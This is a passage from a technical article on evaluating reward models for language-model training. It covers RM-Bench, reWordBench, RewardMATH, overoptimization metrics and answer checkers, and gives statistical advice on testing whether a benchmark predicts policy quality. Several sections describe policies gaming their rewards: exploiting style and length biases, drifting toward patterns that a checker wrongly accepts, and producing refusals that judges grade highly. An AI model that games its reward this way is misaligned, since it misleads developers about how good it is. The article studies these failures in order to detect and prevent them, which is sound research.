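| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 | 1172 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 84.6 | 72.2 | 50.2 | 69.0 | 1200 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 82.6 | 71.6 | 50.7 | 68.3 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 85.4 | 70.7 | 45.1 | 67.1 | 1204 |

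A hard accuracy near 50% means an elaborate style raises the score about as much as being correct does. The Skywork model's hard accuracy was 28.4% on math and 30.7% on code.

Of these five DPO labellers, the one with the lowest hard accuracy produced the best policy, and the one with the highest produced the worst. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and DPO gives the policy less chance to exploit a style bias than online training does.

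High hard accuracy can also come from the opposite bias. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct has the highest hard accuracy among the top 20 models, 69.4%, but also the lowest easy accuracy, 57.5%. It seems to penalise elaborate answers, so a policy trained on its scores might become too terse. The gap between easy and hard accuracy is a better measure of style bias than hard accuracy alone.

Some of RM-Bench's hard comparisons are also debatable. In the chat domain, the short correct answers average 40 tokens, while the incorrect answers with Markdown average 489. Some users might prefer a long, useful answer with one factual error to a single correct sentence, but the benchmark always counts that preference as a mistake.

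Liu and colleagues then checked whether hard accuracy predicts the style bias of trained policies. They compared four Tulu 2.5 reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, with the policies trained against them using PPO. They measured style bias as the change in a policy's score on a chat evaluation after adjusting for length and Markdown. Policies trained with reward models that had higher hard accuracy on chat were less biased, but four reward models would line up perfectly by chance one time in 24. Ivison and colleagues, who released these models, had also used different prompts in each run, which could affect the policies' style.

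Across math, code and safety tasks, RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with policy performance (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). The p-values are consistent with 12 data points, presumably from four reward models on three kinds of task, which would not be independent. Liu and colleagues used normal accuracy for code, because code answers tend to share one style, and hard accuracy for the other tasks. Choosing the measure by task gave RM-Bench more room to fit the policy results. This evidence is too weak to support their description of the link as strong.

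### The same answers in different words

A policy can also exploit a reward model's sensitivity to wording. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters RewardBench's prompts and answers in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some changes imitate ordinary noise, such as typos or paraphrases. Others are more artificial, such as extra quotation marks, and some apply only to code, math or safety.

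The math changes revealed a flaw in RewardBench itself. Every right answer in its math pairs has the final result in a box, and every wrong answer has it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%, which shows that part of the original score had come from recognising the format.

Ten leading reward models and judges all lost accuracy when the original pairs were changed, and some of the more adversarial changes pushed accuracy below 50%. Of the seven models that output a score directly, the one that was most accurate on the original pairs also lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

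These drops may understate the problem for training. Wu and colleagues usually change both answers in a pair in the same way, so a bonus for a particular phrasing largely cancels out. In training, one answer in a group can have the phrasing while the others don't. Some changes also moved the scores a lot without much changing which answer scored higher, which could make reinforcement learning less stable.

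Wu and colleagues then trained a sturdier reward model. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase each training answer y into a version y′, and minimised

(r(y) − s)² + 10 · (r(y) − r(y′))²

where s is the human rating. If the reward model gives the original answer exactly its human rating of 4 but gives the paraphrase 3, the first term is 0 and the second is 10. A reward model that gave every answer the same score would make the second term zero, so robustness is useful only together with accuracy.

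| RewardBench section | Original pairs, ordinary model | Original pairs, sturdier model | Altered pairs, ordinary model | Altered pairs, sturdier model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The more robust model saw only paraphrases in training, but it also handled most other kinds of change better than the ordinary model. It scored lower on the original pairs in all four sections, so a developer choosing by those scores would have rejected it. Yet it selected better responses in best-of-64, and fine-tuning a policy on those selections also produced a better policy. Responses obtained with the more robust model won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with the ordinary one.

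The policy test has two limitations. Llama-3-70B-Instruct both wrote the paraphrases and judged the results, although the advantage remained after a stricter control for length. Neither method involves online reinforcement learning, where robustness should matter most. Later work, including *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), has used reWordBench to compare other training methods.

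### One right solution against nine wrong ones

Another weakness of RewardBench's math pairs is that people wrote the right solutions, which average 219 tokens, while GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, which tend to be longer. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RewardMATH to remove this difference. GPT-4 rewrites the human solutions step by step, and the reward model must score each rewritten solution above nine wrong ones from various models.

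Scores are much lower in this format. *AceMath* (2024), a report on training models for math, notes that accuracy on RewardBench's math pairs can exceed 95%, while most reward models get around 30% or less on RewardMATH. As on RewardBench 2, part of the drop comes from having to beat more wrong answers. If the comparisons were independent, a reward model that beat one wrong solution 87% of the time would beat all nine about 30% of the time.

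Reward models also rank differently on RewardMATH than on RewardBench. According to *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, a small Pythia-based reward model near the top of RewardBench scored below the model that RewardBench ranked last. InternLM2-7B-Reward came first on RewardMATH. It also has the highest math score among RM-Bench's top 20 and was one of Frick and colleagues' four good DPO labellers. Most language-model judges scored close to zero on RewardMATH because they gave all ten solutions the same rating.

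Kim and colleagues then used the reward models for best-of-n sampling from a math policy. Gold reward fell less as n grew with reward models that had higher RewardMATH scores. RewardBench scores had no consistent relation to the size of the fall, and some of the top models on RewardBench led to overoptimization quickly.

### Judging a benchmark by overoptimization

The same group went on to ask which features of a benchmark make it track overoptimization. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 public reward models with 16 benchmark designs, all based on the same 500 math problems. They measured overoptimization by fitting the best-of-n curve from Gao and colleagues to the gold reward, f(x), and to the reward model's own score, g(x), where x is the square root of the KL divergence. Then

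γ = (area between f and g) / (area under f)

A γ of 0 means the reward model's score and the gold reward follow the same curve. Suppose the reward model's score rises as g(x) = x up to x = 2.4, which corresponds to roughly best-of-1,000. If the gold reward follows x(1 − 0.1x), γ is 0.19. If the gold reward instead follows x(1 − 0.3x), it peaks at about x = 1.7 and then falls, and γ is 0.92.

Kim and colleagues calculated γ once with another reward model as the gold standard and once with the correctness of the selected solution. Lower γ was associated with better results in best-of-64 and PPO, with an r² (squared Pearson correlation) above 0.7 for PPO. The best-of-64 correlation on the same 500 problems is almost guaranteed, because γ is calculated from answers selected for those problems. PPO and a second set of exam problems are fairer tests.

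Measuring γ takes over 500,000 generated answers for each pair of reward model and policy, so a small benchmark that predicts it would be useful. The table shows how closely seven of the designs matched γ for two policies, with correctness as the gold standard.

| Right solutions | Wrong solutions | r², MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | r², Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One by a person (RewardBench's format) | One by GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
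| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One by GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One by GPT-4o in three styles (RM-Bench's format) | One by GPT-4o in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from random models (like RewardMATH) | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three from random models, all must beat all wrong ones | Three from random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |
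| Three from random models, average over pairs | Three from random models | 0.89 | 0.71 |

Kim and colleagues advise benchmark builders to make right and wrong answers differ as little as possible except in correctness, to include several comparisons for each prompt, and to use answers from many models. Judging by the table, the source of the wrong answers seems to matter most. Replacing GPT-4's solution with one from a random model raised r² from 0.18 to 0.82 for the first policy, while going from one wrong solution to nine added only another 0.12. This fits Wen and colleagues' finding that extra answers per prompt help only a little.

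They also warn against designing a benchmark only to match γ. One design had an r² of nearly 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO results, while the design that best matched PPO results had an r² above 0.83 with them. Repeatedly adjusting a benchmark to match γ might produce one that works only for a particular algorithm and its settings. Because γ comes from best-of-n, matching it may favor benchmarks that strictly test the top-ranked answer, while PPO also learns from the scores of the other answers. Fourteen reward models are too few to establish the gap between 0.74 and 0.83, but the reasoning holds without it.

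The advice carried over less clearly to other subjects. In a test with nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling, the new design predicted coding results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. On safety, RM-Bench scores correlated strongly and negatively with the results. The new design had a Spearman correlation above 0.6, but a random ordering of nine models would reach that about one time in 20, and its r² was not significant.

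### More accurate checkers, worse policies

Math training often uses an answer checker instead of a reward model. The checker gives a reward of 1 if the policy's final answer matches a known correct one, and 0 otherwise. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared checkers built from handwritten rules with language models used as checkers.

The rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but on average they rejected 14% of the right ones, usually because the answer was in an unexpected form. For example, "3 hours" may not match "180 minutes". They also rejected more right answers from stronger policies, which can solve problems with more complicated answers.

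Huang and colleagues therefore had a language model recheck the answers that the rules had rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and averaged its results over six math evaluations. Precision is the share of answers accepted by the checker that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that it accepts, both measured only on answers that the rules had rejected.

| Second checker | Precision | Recall | Policy's best average |
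| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (rules only) | | | 55.0 |
| 1.5B model, not trained as a checker | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| 1.5B model, trained as a checker | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |

The trained checker was better on both measures, but the policy trained with it lost most of the improvement. During training, the policy drifted toward patterns that the checker wrongly accepted, so its reward rose without a matching rise in correct answers. The scores in the table come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show any later decline.

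A checker can reject right answers or accept wrong ones, and these errors affect training very differently. Suppose a checker accepts 86% of right answers and no ordinary wrong ones. Right answers still earn 0.86 more reward on average than ordinary wrong ones, so the policy moves toward them, but more slowly. If the checker also accepts one rare kind of wrong answer every time, that kind earns a reward of 1, which is more than right answers earn on average, and training will favor it.

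Huang and colleagues also tested the checkers with answers designed to mislead them. Checkers that write out their reasoning before a verdict were easy to mislead, whether or not they had been trained for the task. Checkers that output only a verdict were much harder to mislead, and a training run with one of them showed no exploitation. A developer can run such tests before training, but they find only the weaknesses that someone thought to test.

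### Warning signs during training

The clearest warning sign is a reward that rises while a separate measure of quality stalls or falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that optimizing a policy against a fixed reward model almost always raises that model's score, so a rising reward alone is little evidence that the policy has improved. Huang and colleagues compared the checker's rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts during training, and the two diverged in runs where the policy exploited the checker. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the same comparison using a second reward model that the policy isn't trained on.

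The second measure needs enough prompts to detect a stall. If a policy answers about half of 200 prompts correctly, the margin of error is about 7 points, so a real decline of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 prompts, the margin is about 3 points.

A second judge may have the same weaknesses as the first. For example, both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 gave high grades to the made-up refusals. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. Reading a few dozen answers from each checkpoint takes little time and would have exposed those refusals.

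Longer answers are another sign, and *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt* (2024) calls growing length one of the most common patterns of reward hacking. But answers can also get longer for good reasons, such as when a policy learns to show more steps in a difficult proof. A developer can check whether the policy's win rate still rises after adjusting for length, and whether longer answers to the same prompt get higher rewards even when they are no more correct.

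The policy's internal activations might also help detect overoptimization. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* compared eight overoptimized answers with eight normal ones and found clear differences in the activations. Sixteen answers are too few to show that an alarm based on these differences would work in another run.

Disagreement among reward models can reveal a problem without any labels. Raw scores from different reward models aren't comparable, so a developer should track how far each model's average score has risen since training began, measured in that model's own standard deviations. If the average from the reward model used in training has risen by 3 standard deviations, while one other model's has risen by 0.2 and another's has fallen by 0.3, the policy has probably learned to do something that only the first model overrates. Developers can also train on a combined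 score that penalises disagreement, although Duan and colleagues point out that training and running several large models takes a lot of compute.

Agreement between reward models is weaker evidence that the policy is improving. Reward models trained on the same preference data may all overrate long answers or apologies, and their scores would then rise together as the policy got worse. A reward model trained on different data is more useful for this check, even if its benchmark score is a little lower.

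## How to test whether a benchmark predicts your own training results

A developer who often chooses reward models can check a benchmark before relying on it by training policies with several reward models, ranking the policies by quality, and comparing that ranking with the benchmark's ranking of the reward models. This takes far more compute than running the benchmark, so it is worthwhile only if the result will guide several later choices or one very expensive training run.

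### Fix the policy, prompts and algorithm

All the runs should use the same starting policy, prompts, algorithm and amount of training. The starting policy and algorithm should be the ones the developer plans to use, because Shang and colleagues found that a reward's effect depends heavily on both. A developer who has validated a benchmark for DPO should test it again before using it to choose a reward model for GRPO.

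Identical settings can still make a comparison of reward models unfair, because the same KL penalty in PPO restricts the policy more when the reward model's scores are on a smaller scale. To prevent this, the developer can score the starting policy's answers with each reward model before training, then divide all of that reward model's scores by their typical standard deviation across answers to the same prompt.

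The developer should also decide in advance which checkpoint of each run to compare. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used judges to train story-writing policies with online DPO. They compared a 4-billion-parameter judge trained for the task with an off-the-shelf version. The policy trained with the specialised judge peaked at 803 Elo points but fell to 501 by step 460, when the other policy was at 542. The specialised judge is therefore the better choice only for a developer who keeps the best checkpoint rather than the last. Finding the best checkpoint requires a separate measure of quality during training, so the test should select checkpoints the same way the developer will in real training runs.

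### Choose realistic candidates

The candidates should be reward models that the developer would seriously consider using. For example, Frick and colleagues used popular, high-scoring models in their DPO experiment and left out any that specialised in a single subject.

The candidates still need to differ in benchmark score. If they all score between 74 and 75, the test can't show whether the benchmark is useful. The developer can include a few that score lower but are attractive for another reason, such as their size or their shared lineage with the policy. The developer should also record each candidate's base model and training data, which may later explain a surprising result.

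A deliberately bad reward model is a useful check on the training code, because a policy trained with it should get worse. It doesn't belong in the correlation, since nobody would choose it.

### Run best-of-n, then short training runs

Best-of-n is a sensible first step because every candidate can score the same set of answers. The prompts should be neither too easy nor too hard for the policy. For their benchmark, Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt and generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% were right. This also removes multiple-choice questions that the policy gets right only by an occasional lucky guess.

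Developers should use best-of-n results to rule out only the clearly worst candidates. In the experiments by Malik and colleagues, the two reward models with best-of-16 averages below 40 produced the two worst policies in PPO. But a developer who kept only the top half would also have discarded the third-lowest model, which produced one of the better policies.

The remaining candidates need training runs with several random seeds. Malik and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how many. They had two pairs of reward models with matching settings, and the resulting policies differed by 0.8 points in one pair and 1.3 in the other. This suggests a standard deviation of about 0.76 points between repeated runs. With one run per reward model, the difference between two policies then has a margin of error of about 2.1 points. Three runs each reduce it to 1.2 points, and five to 0.9. This estimate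 is based on only two pairs, so the developer should measure the variation again in the new setup.

Every candidate should get the same number of attempts. If the developer tries ten settings with one reward model and two with another, then reports the best result for each, the first will look about 0.7 points better on average, even if the two are equally good and the settings make no difference.

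Testing nine candidates with three seeds each would take 27 runs, or about 20,700 GPU-hours at the 768 per run that Malik and colleagues needed. Runs a quarter as long would take about 5,200 GPU-hours, but they could end before a later decline appears. A reasonable compromise is to run two or three candidates to full length, including the one that leads after the short runs, and see whether their order changes.

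### Grade the policies independently

The grader should have as little as possible in common with the reward models and the benchmark. Otherwise, a policy may get a high grade because the grader makes the same mistakes as the reward model used to train that policy.

For their main result, Raychev and colleagues used a gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes. It was right on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its verdicts to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some of these judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced policies with higher peak ratings from the gold judge.

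This is weaker evidence than it looks that a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. The gold judge also answers immediately, and it was trained to do so by the same method as the smaller judges that did better, so they may share more of its errors. The 79% also applies to stories written by people, not to those a policy writes after hundreds of training steps. Raychev and colleagues don't claim that their ranking reflects human opinion, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

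Blind votes by people are the most independent grade, but many are needed. Frick and colleagues collected an average of 2,032 comparisons for each policy. With 400 votes directly comparing two policies, the win rate has a margin of error of 5 percentage points. That is barely enough to detect the 55% win rate that the best reward model in their experiment achieved over the starting policy.

Tests with checkable answers are cheaper and don't depend on a judge's preferences, but they may measure little of what the training was meant to improve. Ma and colleagues criticise earlier work, including that of Malik and colleagues, for grading policies with indirect measures such as question-answering tests or judges without specific criteria. Testing only one kind of task can also hide real differences between reward models. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a 72-billion-parameter reward model led to about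 3% higher accuracy on a math exam than a 7-billion-parameter one, while results on code differed by less than 1%.

*Nemotron-Cascade* also found that the smaller reward model improved chat scores mainly by making answers longer. The developer should therefore compare win rates with and without a length adjustment.

A good compromise is to combine a few hundred human votes, checkable tests, and a judge from a different model family. If these measures rank the policies very differently, a low correlation with the benchmark may come from the grading. The developer should decide which measure matters most before looking at the benchmark scores.

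### Report the loss as well as the correlation

The result should include a rank correlation, its 95% interval, and the loss from following the benchmark:

loss = quality of the best policy − quality of the policy trained with the benchmark's top-scoring reward model

Comparing this loss with the average loss from a random pick shows whether the benchmark helped. The loss is often the more useful number because a developer usually needs only one reward model and doesn't care how the benchmark orders the rest.

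The table applies these measures to the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used in PPO. It compares each model's RewardBench 2 score with the average score of the policy trained with it. "Matched" reward models are built on Tulu and trained at least partly on Tulu's preference data, which is also the source of the policy's training prompts. Three of these are the spoiled models with flipped labels.

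| Reward models included | Number | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Loss from the top pick | Average loss from a random pick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 17 | 0.72 | −0.04 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Matched, including spoiled | 12 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Matched, without spoiled | 9 | −0.26 | −0.33 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| All except spoiled | 14 | −0.72 | −0.72 | 6.2 | 1.9 |

The same experiment can therefore support opposite conclusions about the benchmark, depending on which result is reported. Reporting only the 0.72 would make the benchmark look like a good guide, but its top pick led to a policy 6.2 points below the best one, which is worse than a random pick would have done on average.

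The Pearson correlation of 0.72 comes mostly from one reward model, which scored 6.1 on the benchmark and whose policy scored 38.0, far below all the others. Without it, the correlation for the remaining 16 is 0.21. The Spearman correlation is close to zero even with all 17 included, because it is hardly affected by how far this model falls below the rest.

### Range restriction

The correlation for the matched reward models falls from 0.88 to −0.26 when the three spoiled ones are left out. Part of this drop is due to range restriction. A correlation usually gets weaker when the candidates cover a narrower range of scores, even if the underlying relationship stays the same, because the real differences between policies shrink but the random variation between training runs doesn't.

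If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere, the correlation in the narrower group should be

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation in the wider group and u is the standard deviation of the benchmark scores in the narrower group divided by that in the wider one. The nine good reward models have a standard deviation of 5.9, against 19.2 for all twelve, so u is 0.31. This predicts a correlation of about 0.5 among the nine.

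The actual figure, −0.26, is much lower. With only nine models, its 95% interval runs from −0.79 to 0.49, so chance could nearly explain the gap. But a relationship that levels off at a benchmark score of about 50 fits the data better.

The nine policies' scores also have a standard deviation of only 0.39 points, about half the 0.76 estimated for repeated runs, so there may be no real differences among the policies for a benchmark to predict.

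A useful benchmark can also look uninformative if the judges you compare have similar scores, a problem called range restriction. This may have contributed to the correlation of 0.37 in *R-Align*, where the judges' accuracy on HelpSteer3 stayed between about 73% and 76%. The relationship might well have been much stronger among judges ranging from 55% to 85%.

Both figures are correct. The 0.88 measures how well RewardBench 2 separates broken reward models from good ones, and the −0.26 measures how well it ranks the good ones. The test should use candidates similar to those the developer has to choose between.

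### Confounding

Benchmark score and policy quality had a correlation of −0.72 among the 14 reward models that weren't spoiled. Confounding, in which a third factor affects both measures, is a better explanation than a higher benchmark score making the policy worse.

| | Matched | Not matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of reward models | 9 | 5 |
| Average RewardBench 2 score | 60.6 | 69.4 |
| Average policy score | 60.1 | 56.4 |

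The five unmatched models are built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or trained only on Skywork's data. These choices raised their benchmark scores and probably also made them less suitable for training this policy. Combining the matched and unmatched models produces a strong negative correlation, although there is hardly any relationship among the matched models alone.

To check for this, the developer should calculate the correlation separately for each base model and type of training data. If the groups are too small, the developer can train reward models on the same data from two base models, one from the policy's lineage and one from outside it. Comparing the policies trained with each reward model shows how much the base model matters.

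The combined figure still matters to a developer who would download the top reward model without checking its lineage. That developer would have lost 6.2 points, whatever the cause, but only 0.9 points if they had chosen among matched reward models.

### Put an interval on the correlation

The usual way to calculate an interval for a Pearson correlation r from n reward models is to convert it to

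z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

then add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), and convert both ends back with r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1).

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 with nine reward models, which gives a z of 1.02 and a margin of 0.80. The interval for the correlation runs from 0.22 to 0.95, so their benchmark could be a weak predictor or an excellent one. At the same correlation, they would need 21 reward models to get the lower end above 0.5.

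Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results across 113 reward models, which gives a confidence interval of 0.82 to 0.91. That interval is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that the reward models are independent. They trained 120 reward models from a handful of base models and mixtures of two preference datasets, often changing only the learning rate or the number of epochs. Ten versions of one reward model provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones. If the 113 provided only as much evidence as 20 independent models, the interval would be 0.70 to 0.95.

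Nobody can know the true correlation exactly, but the developer can remove one family of reward models at a time and recalculate it. If the correlation changes a lot without one family, it depends on that family and may not hold for a new one.

The formula also assumes that both measures are roughly normally distributed. Its result is misleadingly precise when one or two extreme models produce the correlation, as with the 0.72. A quick plot of the benchmark scores against the policy scores would show the problem.

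### Predicting the policy without training it

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the policy that a new reward would produce without training on that reward. The method combines policies already trained from the same starting point on other rewards. A developer who has carried out the training runs above could combine those policies to preview the next candidate reward.

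The method relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which each answer's probability is proportional to π₀ · e^(r/β). If the new reward is a weighted sum of old rewards, with weights α₁, α₂ and so on, the best policy for the new reward is

π_new ∝ π₀ · (π₁/π₀)^α₁ · (π₂/π₀)^α₂ · …

where π₀ is the starting policy and π₁ and π₂ are the policies trained on the old rewards. Suppose the starting policy chooses between answers A and B with equal probability, the first trained policy chooses A 80% of the time, and the second chooses A 40% of the time. Their odds of A are 4 and 2/3. With weights of 0.5 each, the new odds are √4 × √(2/3), or about 1.63, so the predicted policy chooses A 62% of the time.

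Nobody can apply this formula to every possible answer of a language model. PoEM instead applies it to the next token, over and over:

log π_new = log π₀ + Σ αₖ (log πₖ − log π₀) + constant

This isn't exactly the same as combining the probabilities of whole answers, but in three tests the difference barely affected the reward.

To find the weights, the developer collects several answers to each prompt in a set and scores them with the new reward model. For each answer, the developer also subtracts the log probability under the starting policy from the log probability under each trained policy. The developer then subtracts each prompt's average from the scores and from each policy's differences, and uses regression to find the weights that best predict the scores from the differences. In tests with rewards computed by simple programs, about 100 prompts with four answers each gave nearly the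 same weights as 323 prompts.

When the new reward isn't a weighted sum of the old ones, the prediction may fail. A coverage score estimates the risk in advance, using prompts that the regression hasn't seen:

coverage = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared scores)

Both sums use scores relative to the prompt's average. A coverage of 1 means the old policies predict the new scores perfectly, and 0 means they predict them no better than the average does.

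Hamidieh and colleagues tested coverage by leaving out one trained policy at a time and predicting it from the others. They counted a prediction as a failure if it achieved less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the starting policy was. Only 3 of 23 predictions with good coverage failed, compared with 15 of 27 with poor coverage. But no single coverage threshold works in every case. Coverage was close to zero for one set of four reward models, yet the predictions achieved 56% to 83% of the gain because the reward models largely agreed with one another.

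### A test on the RewardBench 2 leader

Using two collections of trained policies, Hamidieh and colleagues also tried to predict the result of PPO with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranks first in Malik and colleagues' table.

| Policies combined | Share of the reward gain | Closeness to the trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five, trained with smaller Skywork-V2 reward models | All of it | Closer than a second PPO run on 325 of 347 prompts |
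| Nine, trained with other groups' reward models | 0.60 | Slightly closer than the starting policy |

The first result is impressive because a second run with the same reward model is about as good a prediction as anyone could expect. But the smaller reward models were trained on the same preference data as the large one. Two of the five policies also achieved the reward gain on their own, although neither was as close to the trained policy as the combination was. A developer could have learned much of this by training with a smaller reward model from the same family.

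Those two policies came from reward models that score 74.7 and 75.5 on RewardBench 2, against 84.1 for the leader. The gap of about 9 points again made little difference to the reward gain, even though the leader was also the grader.

The second result is closer to the situation of a developer with an unfamiliar reward model. In that test, PoEM did worse than best-of-16, which achieved 0.70 of the gain. Adding the nine unrelated policies to the five related ones lowered the gain to 0.88, so a larger collection isn't always better. Both tests involve only one target reward model.

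### Limits of the prediction

All the reward model experiments started from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small policy, and Hamidieh and colleagues haven't tested larger models or longer training. The method also needs several policies trained from the same starting point, and all of them must run together to generate each token. It worked less well with policies trained by offline DPO, because combinations of them often achieved the expected reward but didn't produce the same kinds of answers as the trained policy.

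The method is also likely to miss rare flaws that training would exploit, because the few hundred answers used to find the weights may contain no examples of them. Coverage could then be high even if real training would teach the policy to exploit such a flaw. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they haven't tested whether PoEM predicts unintended effects.

The PoEM paper measured success by the new reward model's own score and by the predicted policy's similarity to the trained policy. To find out whether the predicted policy is any good, a developer would still have to grade its answers independently. Nobody has yet shown that PoEM can rank several reward models by the quality of the policies they produce, which it would have to do to replace short training runs.
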